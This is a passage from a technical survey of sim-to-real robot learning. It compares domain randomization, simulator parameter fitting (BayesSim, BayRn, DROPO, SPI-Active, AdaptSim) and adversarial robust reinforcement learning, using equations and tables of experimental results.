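where xₙ is the summary of the run with parameters ξₙ, and q is the distribution that the network outputs. Given the summary of a real run, the trained network outputs the posterior directly. The distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, so it can have several separate peaks.

In a test on balancing a pole on a cart, Ramos and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 simulated runs and then gave it ten runs from a simulator with hidden settings. The posterior included both longer, lighter poles and shorter, heavier ones, because either could explain the motion.

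Ramos and colleagues also trained policies for two tasks with a simulated Fetch arm and an unknown friction coefficient. When the arm could keep pushing a puck and correct its mistakes, training on the full prior range worked very well, as Peng and colleagues' experiment would suggest. When the arm had to slide the puck to a distant target with a single hit, the policy trained on the full range did badly, and the one trained on the posterior did much better near the true friction. The right hit depends on the friction, and the robot can't correct it afterward. Ramos and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where some setting of the parameters could always reproduce the data.

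### Fitting to the return instead of the motion

SimOpt and BayesSim both assume that a simulator whose motion fits the real robot's will also produce a good policy. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, dropped that assumption. Their method, BayRn, searches directly for the training distribution whose policy earns the highest return on the real robot:

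choose φ to maximize J_real(π_φ), where π_φ is the policy trained on simulators drawn from distribution φ

Here φ contains the mean and variance of each parameter. Evaluating each φ requires training a new policy and running it on the robot, so BayRn has to choose candidates carefully. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return of an untried φ and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the φ with the greatest expected improvement over the best result so far. It needs no real data except the return from each run, which is a single number.

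Muratore and colleagues began with five randomly chosen distributions and then tried up to 15 more, with five real runs for each, or up to 100 runs in all. For the final comparison, they trained 20 policies with each method and ran each policy five times. The first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it by moving the arm it hung from. Policies trained without randomization failed completely. BayRn, SimOpt and plain randomization all had median returns above the success threshold, but plain randomization was much less consistent.

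These pendulum results are strong evidence for randomizing, but weaker evidence for fitting the distribution. Plain randomization picked its means and variances at random within set limits and never changed them, so unlucky picks probably caused some of its failures. BayRn's final means were within 10% of the data sheet values. Muratore and colleagues suggest that these small differences together explain why the unrandomized policies failed, but the differences can't be the whole explanation, because plain randomization usually worked with means up to 20% away from the data sheet values.

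The second task was to swing a ball on a 30 cm string into a cup about twice the ball's width. The robot replayed a learned movement without observing the ball, and a person scored each attempt as 1 for a catch, 0.5 for hitting the rim and 0 otherwise. BayRn again improved on plain randomization. SimOpt couldn't be used because it needs recorded motion to compare with simulated motion, whereas BayRn needs only the scores.

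On the pendulum, SimOpt's fit sometimes moved to extreme parameter values, which made the next policy useless. That policy's poor runs then led to an even worse fit, which Muratore and colleagues call a downward spiral. With BayRn, a low return can result from either wrong simulators or failed training, and the return doesn't show which, so one failed training run can steer the search away from a good distribution.

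### Fitting a recording made in advance

SimOpt and BayRn both have to run half-finished policies on real hardware, which could damage it. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, instead fitted the distribution to a fixed set of recordings. These can come from any safe controller, or from a person guiding the arm by hand. For every recorded moment, DROPO works as follows:

1. Set the simulator to the robot's recorded state.
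2. Draw many values of ξ and apply the recorded action in each simulator.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the resulting cloud of next states, and add a small variance ε to allow for sensor noise.
4. Calculate how probable the robot's actual next state is under that Gaussian.

An optimizer then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each parameter to maximize the total log-probability over the recordings.

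Using probabilities instead of squared errors keeps the distribution from collapsing. Suppose the simulated next state is simply ξ, drawn with mean μ and variance σ², and the real next state is s. The expected squared error is

E[(ξ − s)²] = (μ − s)² + σ²

so any spread makes the score worse, and the best distribution is always a single point. Maximizing the log-probability of a Gaussian amounts to minimizing

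ln v + e²/v

where v is the variance of the simulated next states and e² is the average squared error of their mean. The derivative, 1/v − e²/v², is zero at v = e². The best spread therefore matches the size of the errors that the simulator can't otherwise explain.

Tiboni and colleagues argue that although SimOpt uses squared errors, its distribution doesn't collapse to a single point, because a policy trained there would transfer badly and increase the measured differences. But within each round, SimOpt's policy and recordings are fixed, so its updates still favour a narrower distribution. The limit on how far each update can shift the distribution slows this narrowing without removing its cause.

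The clearest demonstration of DROPO used recordings from a single simulated one-legged hopping robot with fixed masses. DROPO fitted the robot's other three masses twice, first in a simulator with the correct torso mass and then in one with the torso mass fixed at 1 kg too low. The table gives the mean and standard deviation fitted to each of the three masses, in kilograms.

| Part | True mass | Fit with correct torso | Fit with light torso |
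|---|---|---|---|
| Second link | 3.93 | 3.93 ± 0.00001 | 4.71 ± 0.67 |
| Third link | 2.71 | 2.71 ± 0.00001 | 3.18 ± 0.21 |
| Fourth link | 5.09 | 5.09 ± 0.00001 | 4.39 ± 0.83 |

When the simulated torso mass was correct, DROPO recovered the other masses and reduced their spread to the smallest value allowed. An incorrect torso mass made DROPO widen the distributions of the other three masses and shift all three means away from the true values, so the means can't be used as measurements. Policies trained on these wider distributions still did almost as well on the original robot as a policy trained directly on it. DROID, an earlier method based on squared errors, fitted single values with almost no spread, one of them about a third too high, and its policies did much worse.

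A real Panda arm pushed an off-centre box like the one in the DORAEMON experiment. The only real data came from a person guiding the arm through a single 13-second movement. DROPO's policies pushed the box as close as 2 cm to the target and consistently beat those trained with DROID, BayesSim and randomly chosen ranges.

Judging by the fitted values, DROPO probably won because it found a better centre for the distribution, rather than because of its spread. It put the mass of the real box at 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of 0.13 grams, and its other spreads were also tiny, so in practice the policy trained for a single box. DROPO put the centre of mass 1.2 cm to one side of the middle along one axis, while DROID put it 2.8 cm to the other side. Along the second axis, DROPO's value was at the edge of the allowed range, which suggests that the fit was compensating for something else.

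The benefit of spread is clearer in a simulated version of the task, where the box's properties did change from one recording to the next. DROPO's policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true distribution, while DROID's did worse than even policies trained on randomly chosen ranges. In another real task, hitting a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target, DROPO and DROID did about equally well. Both methods had fitted very narrow ranges, close to single values, and the robot couldn't correct a shot after hitting the puck.

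BayesSim performed poorly on the real box. One version estimated that the centre of mass was more than 20 cm from the middle in each direction, well outside the box. Tiboni and colleagues suspect that no simulator setting could reproduce the real recording, and that the network therefore received an input unlike its training data. They had also adapted BayesSim to replay the recorded actions, because no policy had produced them. This change may also have hurt its results.

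The engineer must choose DROPO's noise allowance, ε. If ε is too small, DROPO treats sensor noise as variation in the physics and makes the ranges too wide. If ε is too large, it treats every error as noise and returns a single point. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising ε until the average prediction error stops falling by much. DROPO also draws its parameters independently, so it can't represent a relationship between them such as k = m/2.

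### What more data can guarantee

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, proved that this kind of fit is consistent, meaning that it approaches the correct answer as the number of recordings grows. They consider a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, fitted by maximizing the probability of the recorded transitions. As the data increase, the fit converges in probability to

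(μ, Σ) = (ξ*, 0)

where ξ* is the real robot's true setting. The proof assumes that:

- some setting of the simulator reproduces the real robot exactly, and the recordings contain its full state
- the recorded transitions are independent samples from the same distribution
- the simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with ξ
- the search covers a bounded region
- every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition at least some minimum probability
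- only ξ*, with no spread, reproduces the real behaviour in the situations recorded

An additional assumption about how fast the log-probabilities can change with μ and Σ makes the convergence almost sure, which is stronger than convergence in probability. Fickinger and colleagues also relax some of the conditions. For example, successive moments of one run are not independent, but convergence in probability still holds if their statistics are stable over time.

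Under perfect conditions and with unlimited data, the fitted distribution has no spread, so fitting it becomes ordinary system identification and leaves nothing to randomize. The theorems don't establish how many recordings are needed to get close to this limit.

A good fit could also tighten Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the trained policy's loss. For M equally likely simulators, the bound is M × C, where C is the hand-designed policy's largest loss. If a fitted distribution assigns probability α to the true simulator, the same argument gives a bound of C/α. With ten simulators and α = 0.5, the bound falls from 10C to 2C.

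The last condition on the list fails in the example with k and m. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but nothing determines which one it reaches. It could settle on k = 1 and m = 2 with no spread, which would suggest complete certainty about both values.

DROPO's distribution describes how much the physics seems to vary from one recorded moment to the next, whereas BayesSim's posterior describes how unsure we should be about a fixed value. If a parameter has no effect on the recorded motion, an accurate posterior stays as wide as the prior, but a maximum-likelihood fit such as DROPO's may return a narrow range in the wrong place. An engineer who uses DROPO therefore needs a recording in which every parameter that matters affects the motion. Sliding the box only forwards, for example, provides little information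 about its sideways friction.

### Choosing movements that reveal the parameters

Recent work on legged robots chooses the robot's movements for this purpose. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, call their method SPI-Active. They estimated the mass, centre of mass and inertia of a robot's body, along with a limit κ on the strength of each type of motor:

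real torque = κ · tanh(requested torque / κ)

When the requested torque is a tenth of κ, the motor delivers 0.3% less than requested, which is too small a difference to notice. The shortfall grows to 24% when the requested torque equals κ. Gentle walking uses only small torques, so a recording of it, however long, provides almost no information about κ.

The method has two stages. First, the robot performs a mixture of hand-designed and learned movements, and an optimizer searches for the parameters that best reproduce short clips of the recorded motion. The second stage uses those estimates to design a better experiment. It calculates the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted motion depends on each parameter:

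F ≈ (1/σ²) · Σ (∂f/∂ξ)(∂f/∂ξ)ᵀ

Here f is the simulator's prediction of the next state and σ² is the noise variance. The inverse of F sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, so SPI-Active searches for movements that minimize the sum of the diagonal entries of F⁻¹. In the example with k and m, the derivatives of k·u/m with respect to k and m stay in the same proportion for every command, so F has no inverse and no choice of commands makes it possible to estimate k and m separately.

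Training a new policy just to maximize information could make a legged robot move erratically. SPI-Active instead keeps an existing walking policy and optimizes the sequence of speed and gait commands given to it. The chosen sequences were faster and included more pronking, in which all four legs push off at once. This fits the motor formula, in which κ has a noticeable effect only at high torque.

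The main tests used a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, about a third of its own weight. A simpler test applied only the first stage of the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table gives errors on the real robots relative to a policy trained with the standard robot model and moderate randomization.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Walking speed | Body tilt | Humanoid walking speed |
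|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard model, wide ranges | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Fitted, first stage | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Fitted, both stages | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | – |

Fitting the model reduced the error on every task, and the second stage reduced it further wherever Sobanbabu and colleagues tried it. Wide ranges alone helped only on body tilt. The robot had to jump a set distance or follow a path without any feedback on its position, so an accurate model matters more on these tasks than on most. Sobanbabu and colleagues used the data to fit single values, which became the centres of the ranges for training. They still chose the width of the ranges by hand, using the same moderate randomization as in the standard policy.

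Sobanbabu and colleagues also tried fitting the parameters with a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the whole predicted motion. An optimizer can then follow these gradients instead of testing thousands of random settings. On the Go2, this hardly improved the model's predictions. They suggest this is because contact forces change abruptly when a foot lands, which makes the gradients unreliable, and because the policies were trained in a different simulator from the one used for fitting.

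Gradients have worked better for motors. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, fitted a model of a highly geared motor using only the commanded angles and the joint's measured angles and velocities, with no torque sensor. On recordings not used for fitting, its average position error was as low as 7.54 milliradians (0.43°), compared with 14.20 milliradians for a model fitted to torque measurements from a dedicated test stand. The test-stand data came mostly from steady motion, so they contained little information about how the motor behaves when it speeds up or slows down.

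Kovalev and colleagues then trained one walking policy with the fitted motor model and another with the simulator's default model. Over ten runs on the real robot, the policy trained with the fitted model travelled 46% farther on average and turned off course 75% less. They did not train a policy with the test-stand model, so the walking test does not show how much of this improvement that model would have provided.

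## Measure or randomize: a pendulum, linear systems and an excavator

Sobanbabu and colleagues' four-legged robot did better with a fitted simulator and, on most tasks, worse with wider randomization ranges. Rizvi and Tomar studied more systematically how much of their limited time on a real robot engineers should spend on measurement, and how much uncertainty they should leave to randomization. They used simulated pendulums, which let them train hundreds of policies.

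### A pendulum with hidden mass and length

A motor had to swing a pendulum up and balance it. A simulator with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5 stood in for the real pendulum, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. In each run, the program:

1. applied random torques to the hidden pendulum for n rollouts and recorded the motion with a noisy velocity sensor
2. searched for the mass and length that best predicted each next velocity
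3. trained a policy in simulators whose mass and length each varied by up to a fraction w around these estimates
4. tested the policy on the hidden pendulum

Rizvi and Tomar tried five values of n, from 0 to 50, and five values of w, from 0 to 0.5. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, for 250 runs. With n = 0, they used the initial guess instead of the estimates. They also trained policies on the whole plausible range, 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

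| Real rollouts | Training range | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Within 50% of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Five rollouts closed most of the gap, and using more than ten added almost nothing. When any rollouts were available, widening the range never helped. The widest range lowered performance by 165 to 198 points, depending on the number of rollouts, and even w = 0.2 lowered it by 18 to 35.

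After 50 rollouts, the estimates were still 0.64 from the true pair of values on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Sensor noise biases the fit, and more rollouts of the same kind would not remove that bias. The task evidently tolerates errors of this size, at least in some directions.

The value of measuring also depended on how wrong the guess was. Measurement gained only 29 points when the hidden mass and length were 1.5 and 1.2, but 377 when they were 2.5 and 2.0. In the second case, a wide randomization band did help when there was no data, because it extended towards the true values.

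### Why covering the true pendulum was not enough

Training on the whole plausible range, which included the hidden pendulum, was no better than training on a wrong guess. One reason is that few training pendulums resembled the hidden one, since only about 1.6% of uniform draws put both the mass and the length within 10% of their true values. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

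The pendulums can also need different torques at the same angle and velocity. The torque from gravity is proportional to mass times length, which varies a hundredfold over this range, while the motor's limit stays at 2 N·m. The motor can lift the lightest pendulum directly, but it has to swing the heavier ones back and forth to build up speed.

A policy with memory could tell the pendulums apart by how they respond to the first few torques. Rizvi and Tomar train their policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and mention no recurrent network or observation history. A policy that receives only the current angle and velocity has to use the same compromise for every pendulum.

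In the push example, if ξ can be anywhere from 0 to 3, the best compromise is a blind push of 1.5, with a mean cost of 0.75. Pushing at a measured value with a typical error of 0.3 reduces the mean cost to 0.09. Sometimes no workable compromise exists, as with Fujinami and colleagues' pair of systems, where no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize both. The pendulum results therefore don't show how much performance a recurrent policy would lose by training on a wide range.

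Rizvi and Tomar also acknowledge that training on the wide ranges may have needed more than the 75,000 steps each policy received, and that the motor has little control over the most extreme pendulums. Their problem also favoured measurement because it had only two unknown parameters, both could be estimated from the recordings, and there was no structural mismatch.

Ranges that are too wide also make walking robots cautious, because the same way of moving has to be safe on very different robots. Cha and colleagues' humanoid, for example, followed speed commands less accurately with wide ranges than with intermediate ones. In the position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues from the humanoid maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin write that this caution has led teams to abandon randomization "in favor of more rigorous system identification".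 That overstates the change, because many recent humanoid projects still randomize, though over fairly narrow ranges.

### The same choice in linear systems

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed this choice for systems simple enough to allow proofs. The state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + noise

and the controller sets u = K·x. The cost is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared states and commands. The engineer doesn't know A and B, so they run N experiments with random commands and estimate both by least squares. The data also give an ellipsoid of values that very probably contains the true ones. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to choose K:

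- **Point-estimate design** treats the estimates as exact.
- **Robust control** minimizes the largest excess cost over the ellipsoid, where excess cost is the amount above the best possible cost for that system.
- **Domain randomization** minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

For large N, their upper bounds on the excess cost on the real system are, up to constant factors:

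point-estimate design and domain randomization: tr(H·F⁻¹) / N

robust control: d·‖H·F⁻¹‖ / N

H describes how sharply errors in the parameters raise the cost, F is the Fisher information in one experiment, and d is the number of unknown parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of all the parameters, while the robust-control bound counts the largest contribution d times. If three parameters contribute 4, 1 and 1, the bounds are 6/N for domain randomization and 12/N for robust control. No method can beat domain randomization's rate by more than a constant factor, so domain randomization is asymptotically sample-efficient. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is slower, but they haven't proved it.

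With few experiments, a controller designed from a point estimate can fail to stabilize the system. In one example, the state of a one-dimensional system grows by 5% per step without control, so a = 1.05, and the design objective heavily penalizes large commands. An estimate of a = 1.01 leads to the controller u = −0.0424·x. The real state is then multiplied by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 at every step, so it grows without limit.

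Suppose the engineer instead randomizes a between 0.96 and 1.06. Any controller that leaves part of this range unstable has an infinite average cost, so K must be below −0.06, which is also enough to stabilize the real system.

Fujinami and colleagues found the same pattern in 500 repetitions with a three-dimensional system. Randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than point-estimate design needed. As the data increased, randomization overtook robust control and matched point-estimate design. They showed the advantage of randomization with little data only numerically, and their proof for randomization requires more experiments than the one for point-estimate design.

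The theory doesn't contradict Rizvi and Tomar's results, because its training range shrinks as data accumulate, whereas their widest band stayed at 50% of the estimate throughout. The range's width is proportional to 1/√N, so going from 5 to 50 experiments narrows it by a factor of about 3.2. The bound for randomization also includes a term that grows with the variance of the training distribution, so with plenty of data the bound is lowest with no spread. Fujinami and colleagues kept some spread as protection when data are scarce.

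The two papers' results differ when data is limited. Fujinami and colleagues found that randomization beat point-estimate design with few recordings of their own simulated pendulum, but Rizvi and Tomar found no benefit from randomization after five rollouts.

This may be because Fujinami and colleagues applied a penalty of 50 for every step the pendulum spent more than 45° from upright, which made using too little torque much worse than using too much. Their controller also planned each action by simulating 15 sampled pendulums instead of training a policy, so a wide randomization range could not slow training. Training can be an obstacle even in linear systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient training finds the controller that performs best on average, but the proof only covers sampled systems that are similar enough.

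### An excavator in changing soil

Both the pendulum experiment and the linear theory assume that the system stays the same after measurement and that the simulator has the right equations. Neither assumption holds for an excavator digging obstacles out of the ground. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 12-ton excavator. Before each scoop, the policy receives a depth map of the ground and a map of the visible parts of the obstacle, then chooses where to dig, how deep, and how far to drag the bucket.

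Every scoop rearranges the soil, and much of the obstacle may be buried, so measurements taken beforehand cannot fully describe what the bucket will meet. The simulator also represents soil as coarse cubes, so it cannot match real soil exactly, whatever its parameters. Kadokawa and colleagues varied the soil's friction from 0.4 to 1.0 and the mass of each cube from 10 to 30 kg, and they built obstacles from one to eight boxes. As a rough check, they gave the real and simulated machines the same digging commands and found that the bucket paths simulated with varied soil spanned the real ones.

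They then left out one group of randomizations at a time and tested the policies in simulation on seven obstacle shapes.

| Left out of training | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.2% |
| Camera position and depth errors | 76.5% |
| Obstacle properties | 69.2% |
| Soil properties | 61.4% |
| All three groups | 32.5% |

The tests used the full randomized ranges, so each reduced policy faced variation it hadn't trained on. The ranking shows how much each kind of variation matters when it occurs, but not how often it occurs on a building site. Trials on the real excavator provided stronger evidence, with fully randomized policies removing steel obstacles in over 90% of trials and policies trained without the three groups succeeding in fewer than 20%. Kadokawa and colleagues didn't test the groups separately on the real machine.

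Such broad randomization also needed a gradual start. Policies trained in the full soil simulation from the beginning reached only about 20% success after a week, while those that began with the obstacle on bare ground and had soil added later passed 90% within three days. A wide range can therefore look worse than it is when the policy hasn't finished learning, which may also have happened with the pendulum.

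### Tuning the simulator for the task

When no simulator setting reproduces reality, the setting that most closely matches recorded motion may not be the best for the task. Suppose an object's friction coefficient is 0.3 when it slides slowly and 0.5 when it slides fast, but the simulator has only one coefficient. If 90% of the recording shows slow sliding, the least-squares fit is 0.32. For a task that depends on fast sliding, 0.5 is better, even though its mean squared error on the recording is ten times as large.

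In *AdaptSim*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023) chose the simulator's settings by task performance, as BayRn does, but tried to use fewer real runs. They first trained an adaptation policy entirely in simulation. It observes an attempt at the task in a target environment, then raises, lowers or keeps the mean of each training parameter. Its reward is how well the robot performs after retraining with the new settings. They then applied the adaptation policy to the real robot for a few rounds.

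The clearest comparison used a simulated double pendulum and four targets with parameters outside the allowed range. The table compares AdaptSim with a version of BayesSim, which fits the simulator's parameters to the observed motion. A score of 0 means performance equal to uniform randomization, and 1 means the best performance possible with any setting in the allowed range.

| Target | Motion error, AdaptSim | Motion error, BayesSim | Score, AdaptSim | Score, BayesSim |
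|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 11.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 16.4 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

BayesSim's controllers scored lower than AdaptSim's on every target, even though BayesSim matched the motion more closely each time. Ren and colleagues could calculate the best controller exactly for each setting, so failed training can't explain the difference. When the target was inside the range, matching the motion could work just as well. In a simulated bottle-pushing task, BayesSim scored 0.98 and AdaptSim 0.95, compared with 0.68 for uniform randomization.

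When a real arm used a spatula to scoop up thin imitation cucumber slices, AdaptSim succeeded in 60% of trials and the other methods failed. AdaptSim had modelled the slices as ellipsoids, although they were flat cylinders. BayesSim modelled them as cylinders, and the slices slipped off the spatula under its policy. This test had only five trials per method, and AdaptSim had no advantage with Brussels sprouts. Settings tuned for one task may also be wrong for another, which Ren and colleagues did not test.

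An accurate simulator can also make learning harder. Morgenstein and colleagues point out that large humanoids need stiff joint controllers to hold themselves up. If a robot's size grows by a factor c, the stiffness it needs grows as c⁴ but its maximum motor torque only as c³. On a robot twice as large, the same random exploration of joint angles therefore uses twice the share of the available torque. To avoid this problem, they first trained Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator with soft joints and no friction or delay, then used the learned movements as a reference for training in a simulator based on careful measurements. The final policy ran on the real robot, but they gave no success rates.

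### Measure first, then randomize what remains

Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring the parameters that can be measured and randomizing only over the uncertainty that remains. The other results support this rule for parameters that stay constant, affect the recorded motion and exist in the simulator. The training range should then be about as wide as the remaining measurement error and should narrow as more data arrive. Keeping some randomization is most valuable when data are scarce and an error in one direction would make the system unstable.

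If a property such as soil condition changes during use, the randomization range has to cover those changes. When the simulator's structure differs from the real system's, engineers should judge its settings by how well the resulting policy does the real task, because settings that match the recorded motion more closely can produce a worse policy.

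## Randomization against trained adversaries on three simulated robots

Nearly all the policies described so far were trained to maximize their average return over a range of simulators. The alternative, worst-case training, often uses an adversary to find the most damaging conditions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tried both on the same three simulated robots.

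### Training a policy and an adversary in turn

The adversary they built on comes from Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a method usually shortened to RARL. Like random force injection, it relies on the idea that errors in a simulator's physics act as extra forces. In RARL, a trained network chooses those forces. At every step it receives the robot's state and pushes on body parts that the engineer has selected, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. Its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between two phases:

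1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the policy to do its task despite the pushes.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the policy's return.

The engineer has to limit the adversary's forces, because an adversary of unlimited strength could always knock the robot over. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a simulated walker, which kept ending up in states where it could no longer recover and so could learn little. Their remedy gives the adversary less incentive to push when the robot is already close to falling.

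Some of the learned pushes resembled physical errors. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the friction. The policy was therefore trained on something like a slippery floor, although the simulator's friction coefficient never changed.

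Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per robot with an adversary (RARL) and 50 without. On four robots, the RARL policies had higher average returns even when nothing disturbed them, and they were more robust to changes in mass and friction. But the paper compared RARL only with plain training in a single simulator, so it didn't show whether training with an adversary works better than randomization.

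### Why one adversary can mislead

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the weakness of training against a single adversary with a robot learning to walk east while the adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It still leans when the wind stops, and may fall over.

A simple example shows why more training may not help. Let the wind w be anywhere from −1 to 1, let b be the robot's lean, and let the loss be (b − w)². If w = 1, the policy learns b = 1 and has no loss. The adversary then switches to w = −1, which raises the loss to 4, and the policy responds with b = −1. If each side trains fully on its turn, the cycle repeats forever. The lean that minimizes the worst-case loss is b = 0, where the loss is at most 1, but the policy never settles there.

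Adding randomness to the adversary's output doesn't solve the problem. If the wind changes direction at random at every step, its effects mostly cancel, like those of random forces, so the policy gets no practice with a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side.

Vinitsky and colleagues' solution was a population of adversaries. The program picks one at random for each episode and trains it only on the episodes in which it took part. In the wind example, with one adversary at w = 1 and another at w = −1, the average loss is

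½(b − 1)² + ½(b + 1)² = b² + 1

which is lowest at b = 0. The policy therefore trains for the average case over a set of opponents that are each trying to do as much damage as possible. This works only if the adversaries differ. Active Domain Randomization has a training term that pushes its networks apart, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues relied on different random starting weights and chance differences during training. (OpenAI had also blamed a lack of variety for its trained adversaries' weaker results.)

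Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether policies had learned to handle only their own adversaries by running each policy for 20 trials against the adversaries from every training run. Policies trained with one adversary had high returns against their own and very low returns against the others, although all the adversaries had the same strength limit. Policies trained with three did well against nearly all the adversaries. The returns reported at the end of single-adversary training were therefore misleading.

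Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries trained in groups of three may have been weaker, which could also explain the swap test results. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, avoided this problem by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary specifically against it, using RARL's forces on body parts. The table gives the normalized returns under these attacks. The last column is their own method, which trains the policy only against the few adversaries in a population that currently do the most damage.

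| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Population | Worst few of a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The population clearly helped on Hopper. On Half Cheetah its lead was small compared with the variation between runs, and on the two-legged Walker2d it didn't help. When nothing disturbed the robot, it cut Walker2d's return from 0.85 to 0.43. Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over a whole population gives too little weight to its strongest members, and their results fit that explanation.

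### Results with changed friction

Vinitsky and colleagues' adversary added its own output to the policy's motor commands rather than pushing on the robot's body. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) introduced this approach. The policy's commands ranged from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The program limited the two separately, so the policy couldn't cancel the disturbance by always giving its largest command.

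The three robots were Hopper, the two-legged runner Half Cheetah, and the four-legged Ant. For the randomized policies, the program drew two multipliers in each episode, one for torso mass and one for the friction of every surface. Both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 on Hopper. On the other two robots, the mass multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction multiplier from 0.1 to 0.9.

The validation tests covered the same ranges of mass and friction as the randomized training. The eight held-out tests per robot gave some surfaces the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest, a combination absent from every policy's training. For example, Hopper's foot might grip more than usual while the floor was more slippery. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs per method.

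| Robot and tests | Plain training | Randomized | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |
| Half Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
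| Half Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |

On Hopper's eight held-out tests, randomization and training against three adversaries performed nearly the same overall. The randomized policies scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on every test. The policies trained against three adversaries scored 2,080 to 2,240 on five tests but only about 600 on the other three, hardly better than plain training. Those three included both tests that combined a high-friction foot with a low-friction floor.

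So the method that maximizes average performance had a much better worst-case result. This doesn't contradict the theory, since worst-case training prepares a policy only for the disturbances its adversary can produce. An adversary that alters motor commands by up to 0.25 evidently couldn't prepare the Hopper policy for every change in friction.

Randomization scored highest on all eight held-out tests on Ant. Every method scored below 1,400 on four of the tests and above 5,200 on the other four, so the averages don't reflect performance on any single test. The number of adversaries made almost no difference on this robot, and five did no better than one.

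The ranking reversed on Half Cheetah. Randomized policies had the lowest score on every held-out test, averaging 35% below plain training, while policies trained against five adversaries scored 15% above it. Randomization's deficit is too large to be luck. The five-adversary lead over plain training is less certain, because it was about 800 points and scores on individual tests typically varied by around 1,000.

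### Why randomization failed on Half Cheetah

Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomized policies did much better in low-friction simulators than in the others. They concluded that training had favoured the low-friction simulators at the expense of the rest. The average-case objective allows this because gains in some simulators can offset losses in others.

But such a trade can't fully explain the result, because the randomized policies also did badly on average. In the validation tests, which covered their own training range, they scored 3,864, while policies trained without varied friction scored 5,659. Those policies were better even by the average-case objective, so training with randomization must have got stuck on a poor solution. Vinitsky and colleagues agree that optimization difficulties were partly to blame. Perhaps the randomized policies first learned a way of running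 that suited slippery ground, and any small change towards a better one lowered the return before raising it.

The friction range probably contributed. It stopped at 0.9 times the normal value, so the randomized policies never trained at normal friction, where all the other policies trained. Vinitsky and colleagues then trained new policies with friction from 0.5 to 1.5, and randomization became the most robust method. The new range included normal friction and left out the most slippery simulators, but the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. Starting at normal friction and gradually widening the range, as ADR does, might also have avoided the problem, but they didn't try it.

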